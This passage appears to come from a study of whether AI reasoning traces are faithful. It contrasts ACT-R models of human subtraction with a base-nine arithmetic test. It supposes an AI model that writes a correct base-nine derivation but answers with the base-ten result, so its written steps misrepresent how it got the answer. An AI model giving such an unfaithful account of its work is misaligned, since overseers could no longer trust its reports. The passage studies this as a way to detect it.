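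One possibility is arithmetic in another base. In base nine, borrowing is worth 9 instead of 10, so the units of 52 − 18 become 11 − 8 = 3 and the answer is 33. If an AI model writes a flawless base-nine derivation and then answers 34, which is the base-ten answer, the derivation does not show how it got its answer. However, the human data would no longer apply directly, because an ACT-R model of a practised pupil relies on remembered number facts and few people have memorised the base-nine ones. Psychologists would have to test people on the new task and refit the ACT-R model before anyone could call its steps the human procedure.
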